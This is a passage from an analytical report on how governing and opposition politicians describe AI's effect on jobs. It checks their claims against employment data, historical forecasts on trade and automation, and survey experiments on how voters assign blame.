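It could also reflect who appointed them, since President Biden nominated both. Stephen Miran, who joined the Federal Reserve on leave from chairing Trump's Council of Economic Advisers, was more hopeful about productivity and gave no comparable warning about jobs. In October 2025 he said, "I don't know exactly how AI is going to shake out", according to Semafor's *Miran says impact of AI on labor ‘very difficult’ to predict*. He added that anyone who claimed to know was "a hubristic fool". That criticism applies as much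 to confident reassurance from the White House as to predictions of disaster. With only three governors to compare, it is hard to separate the effect of their independence from that of their political outlook.

Governing politicians have also issued warnings. In Britain, Kanishka Narayan told Parliament in a written answer in October 2025 that AI "will impact the labour market". In another that December, he said the government was "starting to witness" its effects, though their future scale was uncertain. After Prime Minister Andy Burnham made him the country's first dedicated AI minister in July 2026, Narayan wrote of "real risks" for jobs, according to the University of Salford's *Expert comment* (2026). Eastern Eye's *Britain must shape AI future, not rely on others, says Kanishka Narayan* reports that he told The Sunday Times "People are right to be worried" and would not promise an easy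 transition.

By October 1, however, Narayan was complaining of too much gloom about AI in British politics. PoliticsHome's *There Is Too Much Westminster "Doomerism" About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026) reports that he wanted a middle ground between "doomerism" and "boomerism". He may have held the same middle position all along, but critics could quote only the October remark to portray him as playing down the danger, and opponents of AI could quote only the interview to claim him as an ally.

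Vance's tone changed more. In July 2026 he acknowledged fears for jobs on Joe Rogan's podcast, and wrote in a post quoted in Webull's *JD Vance Says AI Could Create Massive Wealth* that "there has to be a middle way" that would "give workers a say in what's going on". The model in the previous section predicted that an official who cared only about votes would grow more reassuring as an election approached. Vance did the opposite four months before the midterms. Trump moved slightly in the predicted direction, from "probably right, maybe a little bit" in May to "AI is going to be positive" in September. Vance's shift looks more like what Weaver called jumping on the bandwagon, if voters had become more worried. But he may have changed his mind, and a few remarks by two men, in reply to different questions, are too little evidence to test the model.

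### Warnings from the opposition

Senator Bernie Sanders's warning of nearly 100 million lost jobs came in an October 2025 report by the minority party's staff on the Senate committee on health, education, labor and pensions. The report's title, as Chueri and Törnberg cite it, is *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers*, and the subtitle states that AI and automation "could destroy" that many jobs in a decade. The figure is roughly 60 percent of current US employment.

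"Could" makes this a claim about what is possible, which is harder to refute than a forecast. The headline number is also a gross loss, which leaves out new jobs. Trump's "millions and millions" has the reverse problem, since he counted jobs created but left out those destroyed. A voter who heard both men would still not know whether either expected total employment to rise or fall, or by how much.

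Sanders also had a policy to promote, a bill to halt the construction of new AI data centers that he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced in March 2026. The administration wants to build data centers, so both sides have a reason to choose figures that suit them, though this does not discredit Sanders's estimate or the administration's optimism.

### What members of parliament say

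Reporters favor striking remarks, so quotations in the news are a poor guide to what politicians usually say. Chueri and Törnberg avoided this problem by collecting 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. The speeches come mostly from floor debates in lower houses and exclude procedural remarks.

Chueri and Törnberg searched for words related to AI and automation in each language and found 19,411 candidate speeches. They then used a language model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, to identify those that concerned work. This left 5,317, about one in 285 speeches in the whole collection. The model also labeled whether a speaker presented AI as a threat to work or an opportunity, and what response the speaker proposed. A speech could receive two labels of each type. The researchers gave the model the text but not the speaker's party or whether that party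 was in government, which reduces the risk that it labeled speeches by the party's reputation.

The lead human coder read 538 speeches to check the labels. The model's labels matched the coder's on whether a speech concerned AI and work in 97.8 percent of cases. On a measure that penalizes both wrong and missing labels and equals 1 for a perfect match, the model scored 0.893 for threat or opportunity and 0.878 for the proposed response. A second person coded 190 speeches that Chueri and Törnberg had chosen for their difficulty. On these, agreement on relevance fell to 85.8 percent, while the other two scores stayed above 0.8. The model seems accurate enough for broad comparisons between parties, though less so for rare labels.

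Few parliamentary speeches concern AI's effect on work, but their share is growing fast. In 2023, 1.06 percent of speeches were possibly about AI, and 18.0 percent of those concerned work. By early 2026, the figures were 1.70 percent and 33.8 percent. Together, these percentages imply that speeches about AI and work rose from about one in 520 to one in 170.

Enablement and investment in AI, such as support for firms that adopt it, made up 55.2 percent of the responses speakers mentioned. Regulation and restriction accounted for 21.8 percent, training for 20.6 percent and compensation for 2.3 percent. Compensation was a broad category that included unemployment benefits, basic income and shorter working hours, yet Chueri and Törnberg's closer analysis of it covered only 125 mentions. About 80 of these concerned income support, across 33 parliaments and more than three years.

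The low figure for compensation may partly reflect timing, since politicians have little reason to debate payments to displaced workers until many voters know someone who has been displaced. But the low figure also means that most parliaments have barely begun to discuss who would pay if the optimistic predictions turned out to be wrong.

Parties differed much more in how they described AI than in how often they discussed it. The shares below are estimates for speeches with a clear view of AI's effect on work. They can total more than 100 percent because a speech may present AI as both a threat and an opportunity.

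| Party family | AI as a threat | AI as an opportunity | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radical left | About 90% | Under a third | Regulation |
| Greens | The more common view | The less common view | Regulation and enablement equally |
| Social democrats | About as common as opportunity | About as common as threat | Enablement |
| Liberals, conservatives, Christian democrats and radical right | About a third | 80–86% | Enablement |

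Radical-right parties talk about AI much as mainstream conservatives do, with an emphasis on national competitiveness. This is surprising because earlier research links exposure to automation with support for these parties, which might have given them a reason to campaign on the threat to jobs. Their position fits the argument that some politicians, even in opposition, play down job losses because they want their country to win the AI race.

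### Governing parties and opposition parties

Comparing governments with oppositions directly would be misleading. If conservatives happened to govern most of the 33 countries, governing parties would sound optimistic even if holding office made no difference. Chueri and Törnberg therefore estimated a model that can be written as

log(p / (1 − p)) = baseline + office + party family + country + year

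where p is the share of speeches that, for instance, present AI as an opportunity. The "office" term captures what is left of the difference between government and opposition after the model allows for the other three.

The remaining difference was in the direction expected from blame avoidance. Governing parties were "somewhat more likely" to present AI as an opportunity and to favor enablement, while opposition parties leaned toward presenting it as a threat and favoring regulation. Chueri and Törnberg treat this difference as secondary to ideology, since the radical left and the parties of the right are estimated to be about 50 percentage points apart on whether AI is an opportunity.

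Canada is an example of both patterns. In 2025 a speaker from the governing Liberals linked public investment in AI to future high-value jobs. A speaker from the New Democrats, an opposition party to the Liberals' left, argued that AI could replace workers and called for income support. The speakers may have differed because only the Liberals were in government, because the parties have different ideologies, or for both reasons.

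Warnings also come from inside governing parties. In 2026 a speaker from Australia's governing Labor Party linked AI to risks for employment or creative work and called for tighter limits. In 2025 a British Labour speaker acknowledged displacement while promoting free training.

Chueri and Törnberg suggest a more innocent reason for the gap. Governments buy AI systems for public services and write national technology strategies, so their members have more occasions to talk about the uses of AI. A health minister who tells parliament about new software for reading scans will probably present AI as an opportunity, without intending to hide job losses.

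The labels are also an imperfect measure of what politicians say about displacement. Only 53.1 percent of the content labeled as a threat concerned job displacement and lost income. Another 14.8 percent was about falling behind in the AI economy, so a minister who warned that the country was adopting AI too slowly could count as presenting AI as a threat. Of the content labeled as an opportunity, 37.8 percent was about competitiveness and innovation. A politician can praise AI for making exporters more competitive and still believe that it will put thousands of people out of work, so a higher share of "opportunity" speeches is not evidence that governments deny job losses.

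The data omit much official messaging. Hassett, Sacks and Yared do not speak in congressional debates, and Sanders sits in the upper house. Written answers such as Western's are not floor speeches. A study of speeches about AI also misses a minister who responds to a wave of layoffs without mentioning AI, which may be the easiest way to avoid the subject.

Chueri and Törnberg also did not apply the stronger test mentioned earlier, following one party into or out of office. British Labour won power in July 2024, in the middle of the period, so the collection includes its speeches from both opposition and government. But their model compares Labour with other social democratic parties rather than with its own earlier speeches, so it cannot show whether Labour became more optimistic about AI once it was responsible for the economy.

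## Checking official claims against employment data, past and present

Officials' claims about AI and jobs are hard to judge because most of the effects are still to come. But US governments made similar claims about trade and earlier kinds of automation, whose effects are now largely known. Officials should be judged on whether they went beyond the evidence available at the time, not on whether their claims turned out to be wrong.

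### Trade forecasts in 1993 and 2000

In September 1993, President Bill Clinton said he believed that the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) with Canada and Mexico would create 200,000 American jobs in two years and a million in five. Gary Hufbauer and Jeffrey Schott published the best-known estimate on his side of the debate in *NAFTA: An Assessment* (1993). They expected exports to create about 316,000 jobs and imports to destroy about 145,000, for a net gain of roughly 170,000. Clinton's two-year figure was a little higher than this, and his five-year figure was almost six times as large.

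Opponents' claims were further from the evidence. The 1992 presidential candidate Ross Perot and the economist Pat Choate warned in *Save Your Job, Save Our Country* (1993) that 5.9 million jobs were at risk.

Neither forecast came true. US employment grew by far more than a million in the late 1990s, but mostly for reasons unrelated to Mexico. In 1995 Hufbauer told the Wall Street Journal that NAFTA's net effect on jobs was about zero. Robert Scott of the Economic Policy Institute, a research group with labor union ties, later estimated that trade deficits with Mexico had displaced about 683,000 jobs by 2010. His estimate is probably too high, because he assumed that Americans would otherwise have made nearly all the imported goods.

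The losses fell heavily on a few people. Shushanik Hakobyan and John McLaren found in *Looking for Local Labor Market Effects of NAFTA* (2016) that wages of high-school dropouts in the most exposed industries grew 17 percentage points less during the 1990s than those of similar workers in unaffected industries. Clinton promised retraining for workers who lost out. By the test used here, his claim of a million jobs overstated the net effect on employment, because he had no good evidence for a gain of that size.

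The second forecast concerned China. Until 2000, Congress could withdraw the low US tariffs on Chinese goods at each annual renewal. A law passed that year made them permanent. Clinton described the accompanying trade agreement as the economic equivalent of a "one-way street", because China would open its markets while the United States kept its existing tariffs. The US International Trade Commission, an independent federal agency, had projected only a modest rise in imports. Scott forecast a loss of about 870,000 jobs over the following decade.

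The eventual losses were probably larger than even Scott expected. In *The China Syndrome* (2013), David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared local labor markets whose industries competed with Chinese imports to those whose industries did not, and attributed about a quarter of the fall in US manufacturing employment from 1990 to 2007 to those imports. Their best-known estimate, 2.0 to 2.4 million jobs lost from 1999 to 2011, comes from a later paper with Daron Acemoglu and Brendan Price, *Import Competition and the Great US Employment Sag of the 2000s* (2016). Only about 560,000 of these were manufacturing jobs lost directly to imports. The rest were at the affected factories' suppliers and at businesses that depended on the factory workers' spending.

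These estimates cover jobs lost to imports, not the total effect of trade. Robert Feenstra, Hong Ma and Yuan Xu, in *US Exports and Employment* (2019), found that growth in US exports to the whole world largely offset the losses from 1991 to 2007. The 2000 law also caused only part of the China shock, since China's own reforms had been making its factories more productive for years.

In *The Surprisingly Swift Decline of US Manufacturing Employment* (2016), Justin Pierce and Peter Schott suggest why the forecasts were so low. Before 2000, a US company that moved production to China risked a steep rise in tariffs if Congress changed its mind. The law removed that risk, and employment fell most in the industries where the threatened rise had been largest. A model based only on actual tariffs would have missed this effect, because those tariffs barely changed. The commission therefore made an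 honest mistake. Clinton is harder to excuse, because his phrase "one-way street" ruled out a surge in imports, a possibility critics were raising at the time.

### Automation from Kennedy to Mnuchin

Officials have sometimes openly acknowledged job losses. At a press conference in February 1962, President John F. Kennedy said the major domestic challenge of the decade was to maintain full employment while "automation, of course, is replacing men." He said the country would need 25,000 new jobs every week to absorb displaced workers and new entrants. Civilian employment grew at about that rate over the decade, rising by about 13 million between 1960 and 1970, and unemployment fell from 5.5 percent in 1962 to 3.5 percent in 1969.

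Congress set up a National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress in 1964, when many people still shared Kennedy's fear of automation. Its 1966 report, *Technology and the American Economy*, concluded that "technology eliminates jobs, not work". The commission blamed high unemployment mainly on weak demand, and the low unemployment of the next few years supports that view. Although it found the net effect on employment reassuring, the commission did not dismiss the gross job losses. It proposed public jobs for people who could not find work and a minimum income for families.

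Fifty years later, President Obama's White House published *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016). It cited estimates that automation threatened between 9 and 47 percent of jobs over the next decade or two, and calculated that automated vehicles alone could threaten or substantially change 2.2 to 3.1 million jobs. Losses on that scale have not appeared in the first decade. The report is unlikely to have understated them, since it included the highest credible estimate as well as the lowest.

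Three months later, in March 2017, Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin said that AI taking American jobs was not on his radar screen and was 50 to 100 years away. No wave of AI job losses arrived while he was in office, but by the test his statement is the clearest understatement of the group. The White House's own economists had just published a range that began at ten years, and Mnuchin gave no reason for choosing a date at least thirty years past its end.

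Presidents and their advisers have been wrong in both directions, and the largest error came from official forecasters using respectable models. Officials who now cite current data on AI have better information than Clinton had about China, but that information has its own problems.

### Unemployment by exposure

US unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, and the country lost 6,000 jobs that month, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). The unemployment rate was low by historical standards, but economists had expected employers to add 90,000 jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also revised its September and October job figures down by a combined 78,000, according to Lichtenberg's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), which also reports the forecast. An official who says the data show no sign of automation job losses is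 therefore relying on numbers that may change within weeks.

The national unemployment rate reflects everything that affects the economy, so one way to isolate the effect of AI is to compare workers who are more and less exposed to it. Neale Mahoney, Erika McEntarfer and Karsen Wahal did this in *What is really happening to jobs?*, published by the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) in July 2026. They used the government's monthly household survey and sorted workers into five groups by the AI exposure of their occupations. If AI were putting many people out of work, unemployment should have risen fastest in the most exposed group. Unemployment in that group had risen by 0.77 percentage points since 2022, compared with 0.85 points in the least exposed group.

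They concluded that there is "little evidence that AI is causing significant job losses right now", which is very close to what the British minister Andrew Western wrote in November. McEntarfer ran the Bureau of Labor Statistics until August 2025, when Trump dismissed her after a weak jobs report, so she has no obvious reason to help the administration. Her agreement supports the simplest explanation for official calm, that ministers are reporting what the data show.

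The comparison could still miss job losses. Someone who gives up looking for work no longer counts as unemployed, and a graduate who has never had a job has no previous occupation to place her in an exposure group. Averages can also hide losses in small groups. Suppose workers aged 22 to 25 hold 5 percent of the jobs in the exposed occupations. If employers eliminated a fifth of those workers' jobs, total employment in the occupations would fall by only 1 percent, and ordinary job growth among older workers could offset the decline.

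Exposed occupations also include some where AI helps workers, so gains there can offset losses elsewhere in the same group. Goldman Sachs economists Sarah Dong and Joseph Briggs instead compared industries by how much they had actually adopted AI. According to Lichtenberg, they found that outside manufacturing, industries with higher adoption had weaker payroll growth, and that higher adoption also went with higher unemployment. They called the relationship statistically significant and saw the clearest effects in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. Industries that adopt AI quickly differ in other ways, including how much they over-hired during the pandemic, so this result is also only a correlation.

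Hassett's claim that companies adopting AI tend to grow is consistent with a study cited by SIEPR, in which firms that bought AI services increased employment by 10 percent over the next two years. But firms that were already growing may have been the ones with money to spend on AI. In Census Bureau data that SIEPR also cites, only 5 percent of firms reported any effect of AI on employment, and they were evenly divided between gains and losses.

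### Young workers in exposed jobs

The strongest evidence of harm comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses data from ADP, which runs payrolls for other employers. It follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, and ranks occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help perform.

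Like SIEPR, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no widespread displacement. Employment at these firms rose about 6 percent between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. In the most exposed fifth of occupations, it rose about 4 percent. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and grew about 10 percent in the other three. The researchers say that young workers' employment in exposed jobs is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with their employment in other jobs. The gap was 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

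Most of this gap comes from employers hiring fewer young people, not from more young people leaving or losing their jobs, so most of it is not displacement and does not appear in layoff counts. A 24-year-old who can't find work as a junior programmer may be worse off than one who got the job and lost it, because the one who lost the job has experience and perhaps unemployment benefits.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive, and the evidence on whether AI is responsible is mixed. Hiring in exposed occupations began to weaken in 2022, when AI was still quite limited and the Federal Reserve had started raising interest rates. The gap shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for education, and it is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. In *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, Meng and Chen (2026) point out that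 young workers in the same kinds of jobs fell behind in a similar way during and after the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09.

However, the gap has kept widening since interest rates peaked. Brynjolfsson and colleagues add in their research summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), that the declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where people use it mainly to assist their own work. Higher interest rates would not obviously produce that pattern. SIEPR reports that once the Stanford researchers controlled for other influences, the decline became notable only in 2024. That timing fits AI better than 2022 does, because by 2024 the models were more capable and more firms used them. AI probably explains some of the gap, but nobody can yet say how much.

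Later ADP figures show little sudden change. In *Canaries Dashboard*, Richardson reports that employment grew 0.1 percent in highly exposed occupations and 1.1 percent in the least exposed in the year to July.

Older workers may have more trouble recovering from a layoff. Lichtenberg's *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (2026) describes Goldman Sachs research which found that people aged 35 and over are affected most after AI-related layoffs, needing about five weeks longer to find a job. This does not contradict the payroll data, because experienced workers can be less likely to lose their jobs but slower to recover when they do.

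### A null result from Denmark

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, had data on who used AI, which the US studies lack. With Statistics Denmark, they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, in 11 exposed occupations that included software developers, office clerks and journalists. They linked the answers to government records of pay and hours, and compared how chatbot users and non-users fared before and after ChatGPT appeared.

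They found no effect on earnings or hours, and could rule out average effects larger than 2 percent two years after ChatGPT's release. Employment of young people in exposed occupations had fallen in Denmark, as it had in the United States, but it had not fallen more at workplaces that encouraged the use of chatbots. If AI were replacing junior staff, one would expect the decline mainly at the firms using it, so this is the best single piece of evidence against blaming AI for the American gap.

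The Danish study is not conclusive. Jobs may have disappeared at firms that lost business to those using AI, and some employers might stop hiring juniors because they expect to use AI later. More importantly, the study's records end in December 2024, and AI has improved greatly since then. An official who cites the study in late 2026 as evidence about today's AI is using two-year-old data about chatbots.

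### How much a null result can rule out

When a study finds no effect, the effect may be zero or the study may be too imprecise to detect it. Meng and Chen worked out which effects US null results can rule out. Employed adults reported spending 4.1 to 6.3 percent of their working hours using generative AI between late 2024 and mid-2026, and saving 1.4 to 2.2 percent of their hours as a result. Meng and Chen asked whether the employment data could rule out that employers had used all of the saved time to reduce employment.

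Their model is

change in log employment = −q × h

where h is the share of an occupation's working time that people spend using AI, and q measures how strongly employment responds. Workers save roughly 0.36 hours for each hour they use AI, so q = 0.36 would mean that employers had turned the whole saving into job cuts. In an occupation where people use AI for 10 percent of their time, employment would be about 3.6 percent lower.

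A well-known comparison by the Budget Lab at Yale found no clear decline in exposed occupations. When Meng and Chen re-estimated it, the highest value of q consistent with the data was 0.39. That is above 0.36, so the data could not rule out the worst case.

In a country with about 160 million workers, a reduction of 1.4 to 2.2 percent would be 2.2 to 3.5 million jobs. There is no evidence that employers have cut close to that many, and some evidence that they have not, since 85 percent of the Danish chatbot users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks at work. The result also depends on strong assumptions, including that employment responds to AI the same way in every occupation, and Meng and Chen made some of their choices after seeing the results. But it is a good reason not to conclude that there is no effect just because a study found none.

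### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Another approach is to count the layoffs that employers themselves attribute to AI. Dong and Briggs counted 208,000 from May 2023 through October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. Americans lost about 200,000 jobs a month to displacement of every kind from 2023 to 2025, so the AI layoffs would be a small part of the total even if all of them were in the United States.

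Monthly counts of job cuts attributed to AI are erratic. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find jobs and tracks announced cuts, recorded 38,579 in May 2026, about 40 percent of all cuts that month, but 1,265 in October. The number rose sharply again in November, bringing the year's AI-attributed total to 142,393, up from 54,694 at the same point in 2025, according to *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026). A few large announcements and changes in what executives think investors want to hear are more likely explanations for the thirtyfold drop between May and October than a decline in AI's ability to do people's work.

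Besides crediting AI for ordinary cost-cutting, an employer can cut staff to pay for AI without having any software that does their jobs. Lichtenberg quotes Andy Challenger, a senior executive at the outplacement firm, as saying that whether or not individual jobs are being replaced by AI, "the money for those roles is." A worker laid off for this reason lost her job because of spending on AI, but no AI took over her work, so the two kinds of count would classify her differently.

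The count of layoffs attributed to AI can also be far too low, because it leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. Goldman Sachs estimated in June that AI was reducing employment in affected industries by a net of about 11,000 jobs a month, roughly twice the average monthly count of attributed layoffs.

Trump overstated the gains when he claimed that AI was creating "millions and millions" of construction jobs. Dong and Briggs of Goldman Sachs estimate that employment in the kinds of construction exposed to data centers has risen 319,000 above its normal trend since 2022. That is more than the number of attributed layoffs, but far less than one million.

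### Asking employers directly

Governments could ask employers that lay people off whether AI contributed. Federal and state laws known as WARN Acts already require large US employers to give advance notice of mass layoffs. Since March 2025, New York's form has included a box to check if "technological innovation or automation" contributed, and employers that check it must name the technology. In a little over a year, more than 160 companies filed notices, and none attributed a layoff to AI or automation, according to the National Law Review. Giella, writing in December 2026, also reports that no notice cited AI in the year after the change.

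The true number is unlikely to have been zero when companies nationwide were announcing tens of thousands of AI-related cuts. Executives may benefit from crediting AI on a call with investors, but saying the same on a government form might bring bad publicity or new regulation. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer whom Giella interviewed, blames a lack of clear guidance on what counts and whether an answer is mandatory. The word "contributed" is vague. If a company closes a call center because of falling sales and buys a chatbot to handle the remaining customers, it could defensibly answer yes or no. An official who cited New York's zero as evidence that AI is not eliminating jobs would be relying on answers that may reflect employers' caution.

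Other governments are trying broader versions.

| Proposal or law | What it would collect | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 951 | Notice to workers when AI or other automation causes a mass layoff, with quarterly statewide totals | Signed in September 2026, in force from July 2027 |
| Connecticut, Public Act 26-15 | Layoff notices that cover any connection to AI or other technological change | In force since October 2026 |
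| New York, AI Labor Information Act | Annual reports on AI's effects from businesses with more than 50 employees | Passed by the legislature in June 2026, still unsigned in late August |
| US Senate, AI Workforce PREPARE Act | Survey questions on AI at work, and disclosure of AI's role in mass layoffs | Introduced in December 2025, not law |

California's law does not change which layoffs require notice or the penalties for violations, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*, so small cuts will still go unrecorded. New York's proposed annual reports would go further by also covering AI's impact on hiring, according to The Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). That matters if most of the harm so far has come from jobs employers never filled.

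The best-known federal proposal is the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced on November 5, 2025. It would require major companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs and other effects on jobs to the Department of Labor every quarter (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2025). The department would publish the figures, including data on hiring and retraining (Broadband Breakfast, *Senators Introduce Bill Requiring Transparency on AI Job Losses*, 2025). The Senate sent the bill to its labor committee, and two Democrats and a Republican introduced a House version in June 2026. Congress has passed neither, so the proposal has produced no figures. If neither passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

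Even if Hawley and Warner's bill passed, it would depend on employers' own accounts of why they cut jobs, as New York's form does. In a March 2026 letter, senators suggested adding questions about AI to existing federal surveys, including how many hires, job postings and layoffs were directly related to a business's use of AI (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). This would at least cover hiring, and employers might answer more candidly if nobody published their names.

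A better method would be to link businesses' survey answers about AI to their actual hiring and wages, as the economist Liya Palagashvili recommended at a Senate hearing in July 2026, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026). Employers would only have to say whether they used AI, and researchers could see what happened to their workforces without asking them about causes. Humlum and Vestergaard did something close to this in Denmark. The method would not settle causation, since firms that adopt AI may differ from others anyway, but it would remove employers' incentive to give a flattering explanation.

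### "No sign in the data" and "little evidence"

Hassett's remark in May 2026 was about people losing jobs, and the official statistics supported him on that narrow question. The payroll research available by then had found slower hiring of young people rather than job losses. But "no sign" was too strong, because companies had attributed some layoffs to AI and the household survey could not have identified them. The remark was a mild understatement, mainly because it was too certain.

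The same words would be harder to defend now. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* that by August, Goldman Sachs analysts were writing that AI's drag on hiring was "clearly visible in official and unofficial employment data", though limited to a narrow set of industries and workers.

Western's claim that there is "little evidence that employers are replacing workers with AI today" is better supported. SIEPR reached nearly the same conclusion from US data, and the Danish study supports it for an earlier period. But Western had been asked about entry-level jobs, where researchers have found the most evidence of a problem, and he did not answer that question. He could have said that young people's employment in exposed occupations had fallen behind, and that nobody knew how much of the gap was due to AI.

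Both statements are poor guides to the future. Brookings notes that earlier technologies took years or decades to show up in economic data, and that findings about today's AI may soon be out of date as it improves. By mid-2026, AI accounted for only about a twentieth of Americans' working hours, so current data mostly reflect an economy that has barely started to use it.

The earlier cases suggest that current employment data can be a very poor guide to what happens next. In 2000, US manufacturing employed about 17 million people, nearly as many as in 1970. An official who said in 2000 that there was no sign of imports causing a collapse in factory employment would have been right, but almost a third of those jobs were gone within ten years, many of them because of Chinese competition. In 1962, unemployment was high enough to make Kennedy's fear of automation look well founded, but seven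 years later it was at its lowest since the Korean War.

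## Survey experiments on blame for automation and offshoring

Employment data can show whether an official's claim was accurate, but not whether voters would have punished a franker one. If voters blame politicians less for jobs lost to machines than for jobs lost to foreign workers, officials have less to gain from playing down the effects of AI. Researchers have tested parts of this idea with survey experiments, in which people read different versions of a story or speech and then answer the same questions.

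### How the method works

To test whether people judge a layoff differently when a machine caused it, researchers can write two versions of a news story that differ only in the cause of the layoff, and randomly assign each reader one version. With a thousand readers per version, the two groups will be nearly alike in every other way, so if their average answers differ by more than chance would explain, the stated cause is responsible. Comparing towns with and without automated factories would not settle the question, because their residents may also differ in age, income and politics.

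If the comparison group in a survey experiment reads about no layoffs, the experiment mixes people's reaction to automation with their reaction to job losses in general. Researchers can separate the two reactions only if every version describes the same job losses.

### Machines, foreign workers and bankruptcy

Baccini, Ciobanu and Pelc (2025), in *The source of economic shocks matters for their political outcomes*, ran a survey experiment with about 3,500 American adults. Participants imagined a company in their area laying off 1,000 employees because it was moving production abroad, replacing workers with new technology or going bankrupt. They then rated from 0 to 10 how far they agreed that political leaders had a role in preventing such layoffs, and how good various kinds of politician would be at preventing them.

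| Change in average score compared with bankruptcy | Automation | Offshoring |
|---|---|---|
| Political leaders should prevent such layoffs | +0.85 | +1.42 |
| Preference for populist leaders | +0.06 (may be chance) | +0.07 (may be chance) |
| Preference for authoritarian leaders | +0.06 (may be chance) | +0.23 |

The populist leaders were political outsiders and politicians who listened to the people. The authoritarian leaders did not feel constrained by rules, accepted that change sometimes requires force, or would help local people even if it upset the rest of the country.

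Participants wanted politicians to act against both automation and offshoring, but more strongly against offshoring. Baccini and colleagues describe the increases as nine percentage points for automation and 14 for offshoring, but these are shifts in an average score, not in the share of people who wanted action.

Only offshoring increased the preference for authoritarian leaders, and the increase was small, from about 5.0 to 5.2 on the scale. Participants were asked who would be best at preventing layoffs, not whom they would vote for. Someone could think an authoritarian leader would be good at keeping a factory open and still not want one in office.

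Baccini and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference but did not test them. Offshoring benefits foreign workers, whom voters can resent as a group, while automation has no such beneficiary. People may also turn to a forceful leader when they feel they have lost control. The survey ended in January 2022, ten months before the release of ChatGPT, so "new technology" probably made most participants think of industrial machinery. According to McGill University's *Only some kinds of job losses cause voters to elect strong leaders* (2026), the researchers plan to study reactions to job losses as new AI technologies emerge.

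*Automation and Public Policy Preferences* (Ladreit 2022) found less reaction to automation. In August and September 2022, 2,977 Americans read an article about a food manufacturer laying off a fifth of its workforce. Some read only that the company was restructuring, while others learned that machines would replace the workers. Learning the cause did not change average support for retraining, financial help, regulation, taxes on firms, tariffs or limits on immigration. The experiment was large enough to detect fairly small effects, about 0.13 points on a scale where answers typically vary by one point.

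Learning that machines had caused job losses made readers more sympathetic to employers. In the comparison group, 35.7 percent said firms were justified in replacing people with robots that did better work at lower cost. The share was 4.2 points higher among those who had read about the machines.

These two studies conflict less than they seem to. A bankrupt company has run out of money, so politicians can do little to prevent the layoffs. Readers told only of "restructuring" have to guess the cause, and those who had already guessed automation would learn nothing from the fuller article. Ladreit also asked mostly about what should happen after a layoff. Nearly 75 percent of the comparison group already supported retraining and financial help, so support had limited room to rise. People may well want politicians to prevent automation layoffs but see no reason to treat the victims differently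 from anyone else who loses a job.

### Candidates who promise protection

Officials also have to consider how their opponents could use the issue. In *Who Can Assert Ownership Over Automation?*, Borwein, Bonikowski and colleagues (2024) showed people in ten countries excerpts from speeches by candidates who promised to protect workers from offshoring, from automation and AI, or from changing consumer demand. Each promise appeared alone, with populist rhetoric, or with both populist and ethno-nationalist rhetoric, making nine versions in all.

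Support for protecting workers was lower when the threat was technology than when it was offshoring. But every style of message appealed to workers who felt vulnerable to technology. A challenger who campaigned on AI job losses might therefore gain less than one who campaigned on offshoring, at least until many more workers felt vulnerable. Incumbents would then have less to fear from the subject, which may help explain why few parties have taken it up.

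### Hiding and relabeling job losses

If votes followed the scores that Baccini and colleagues measured, officials would have about 60 percent as much reason to hide automation losses as offshoring losses (0.85 divided by 1.42). They would also have a reason to attribute offshoring losses to automation. If a factory moved abroad after the government signed a trade agreement, persuading voters that machines had taken the jobs would lower the demand for political action by 0.57 points.

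Blaming ordinary business failure would lower demand even more, by the full 1.42 points, and would also help with automation. An official who wanted to avoid blame for AI layoffs might therefore do best to attribute them to struggling companies. The Malaysian minister R. Ramanan attributed job losses largely to business closures, though he may have been right.

However, the scores may not predict how people vote. Baccini and colleagues asked about political leaders in general, and a voter can believe that leaders should prevent layoffs without holding the current government responsible for a particular layoff.

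People's views on the cause of job losses may also be hard to change. Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) describes three studies in which the political scientist Baobao Zhang gave people evidence that automation was a far greater threat to jobs than trade or immigration. Their views on trade and immigration did not change. A minister's self-serving account of automation may not have much more effect than this accurate information did.

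Many voters may mistakenly blame foreigners for job losses caused by automation. Wu's *Misattributed blame* used a 2016 national survey to show that American workers at higher risk from automation were more likely to oppose free trade agreements and favor immigration restrictions. The pattern held after controlling for the usual explanations of such views, but this correlation does not prove that the workers misidentified the threat.

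Ladreit offers some experimental support. In the comparison group, people who said they had once lost a job to a robot clearly favored restricting immigration more than other participants did. Among readers who learned that automation had caused the layoffs, the gap was less than half as large and could have been due to chance. Ladreit concludes that mistaken beliefs about the cause of layoffs partly drive hostility to trade and immigration. The evidence is weak, because the difference between the two gaps is only about one and a half times its standard error and could easily be due to chance.

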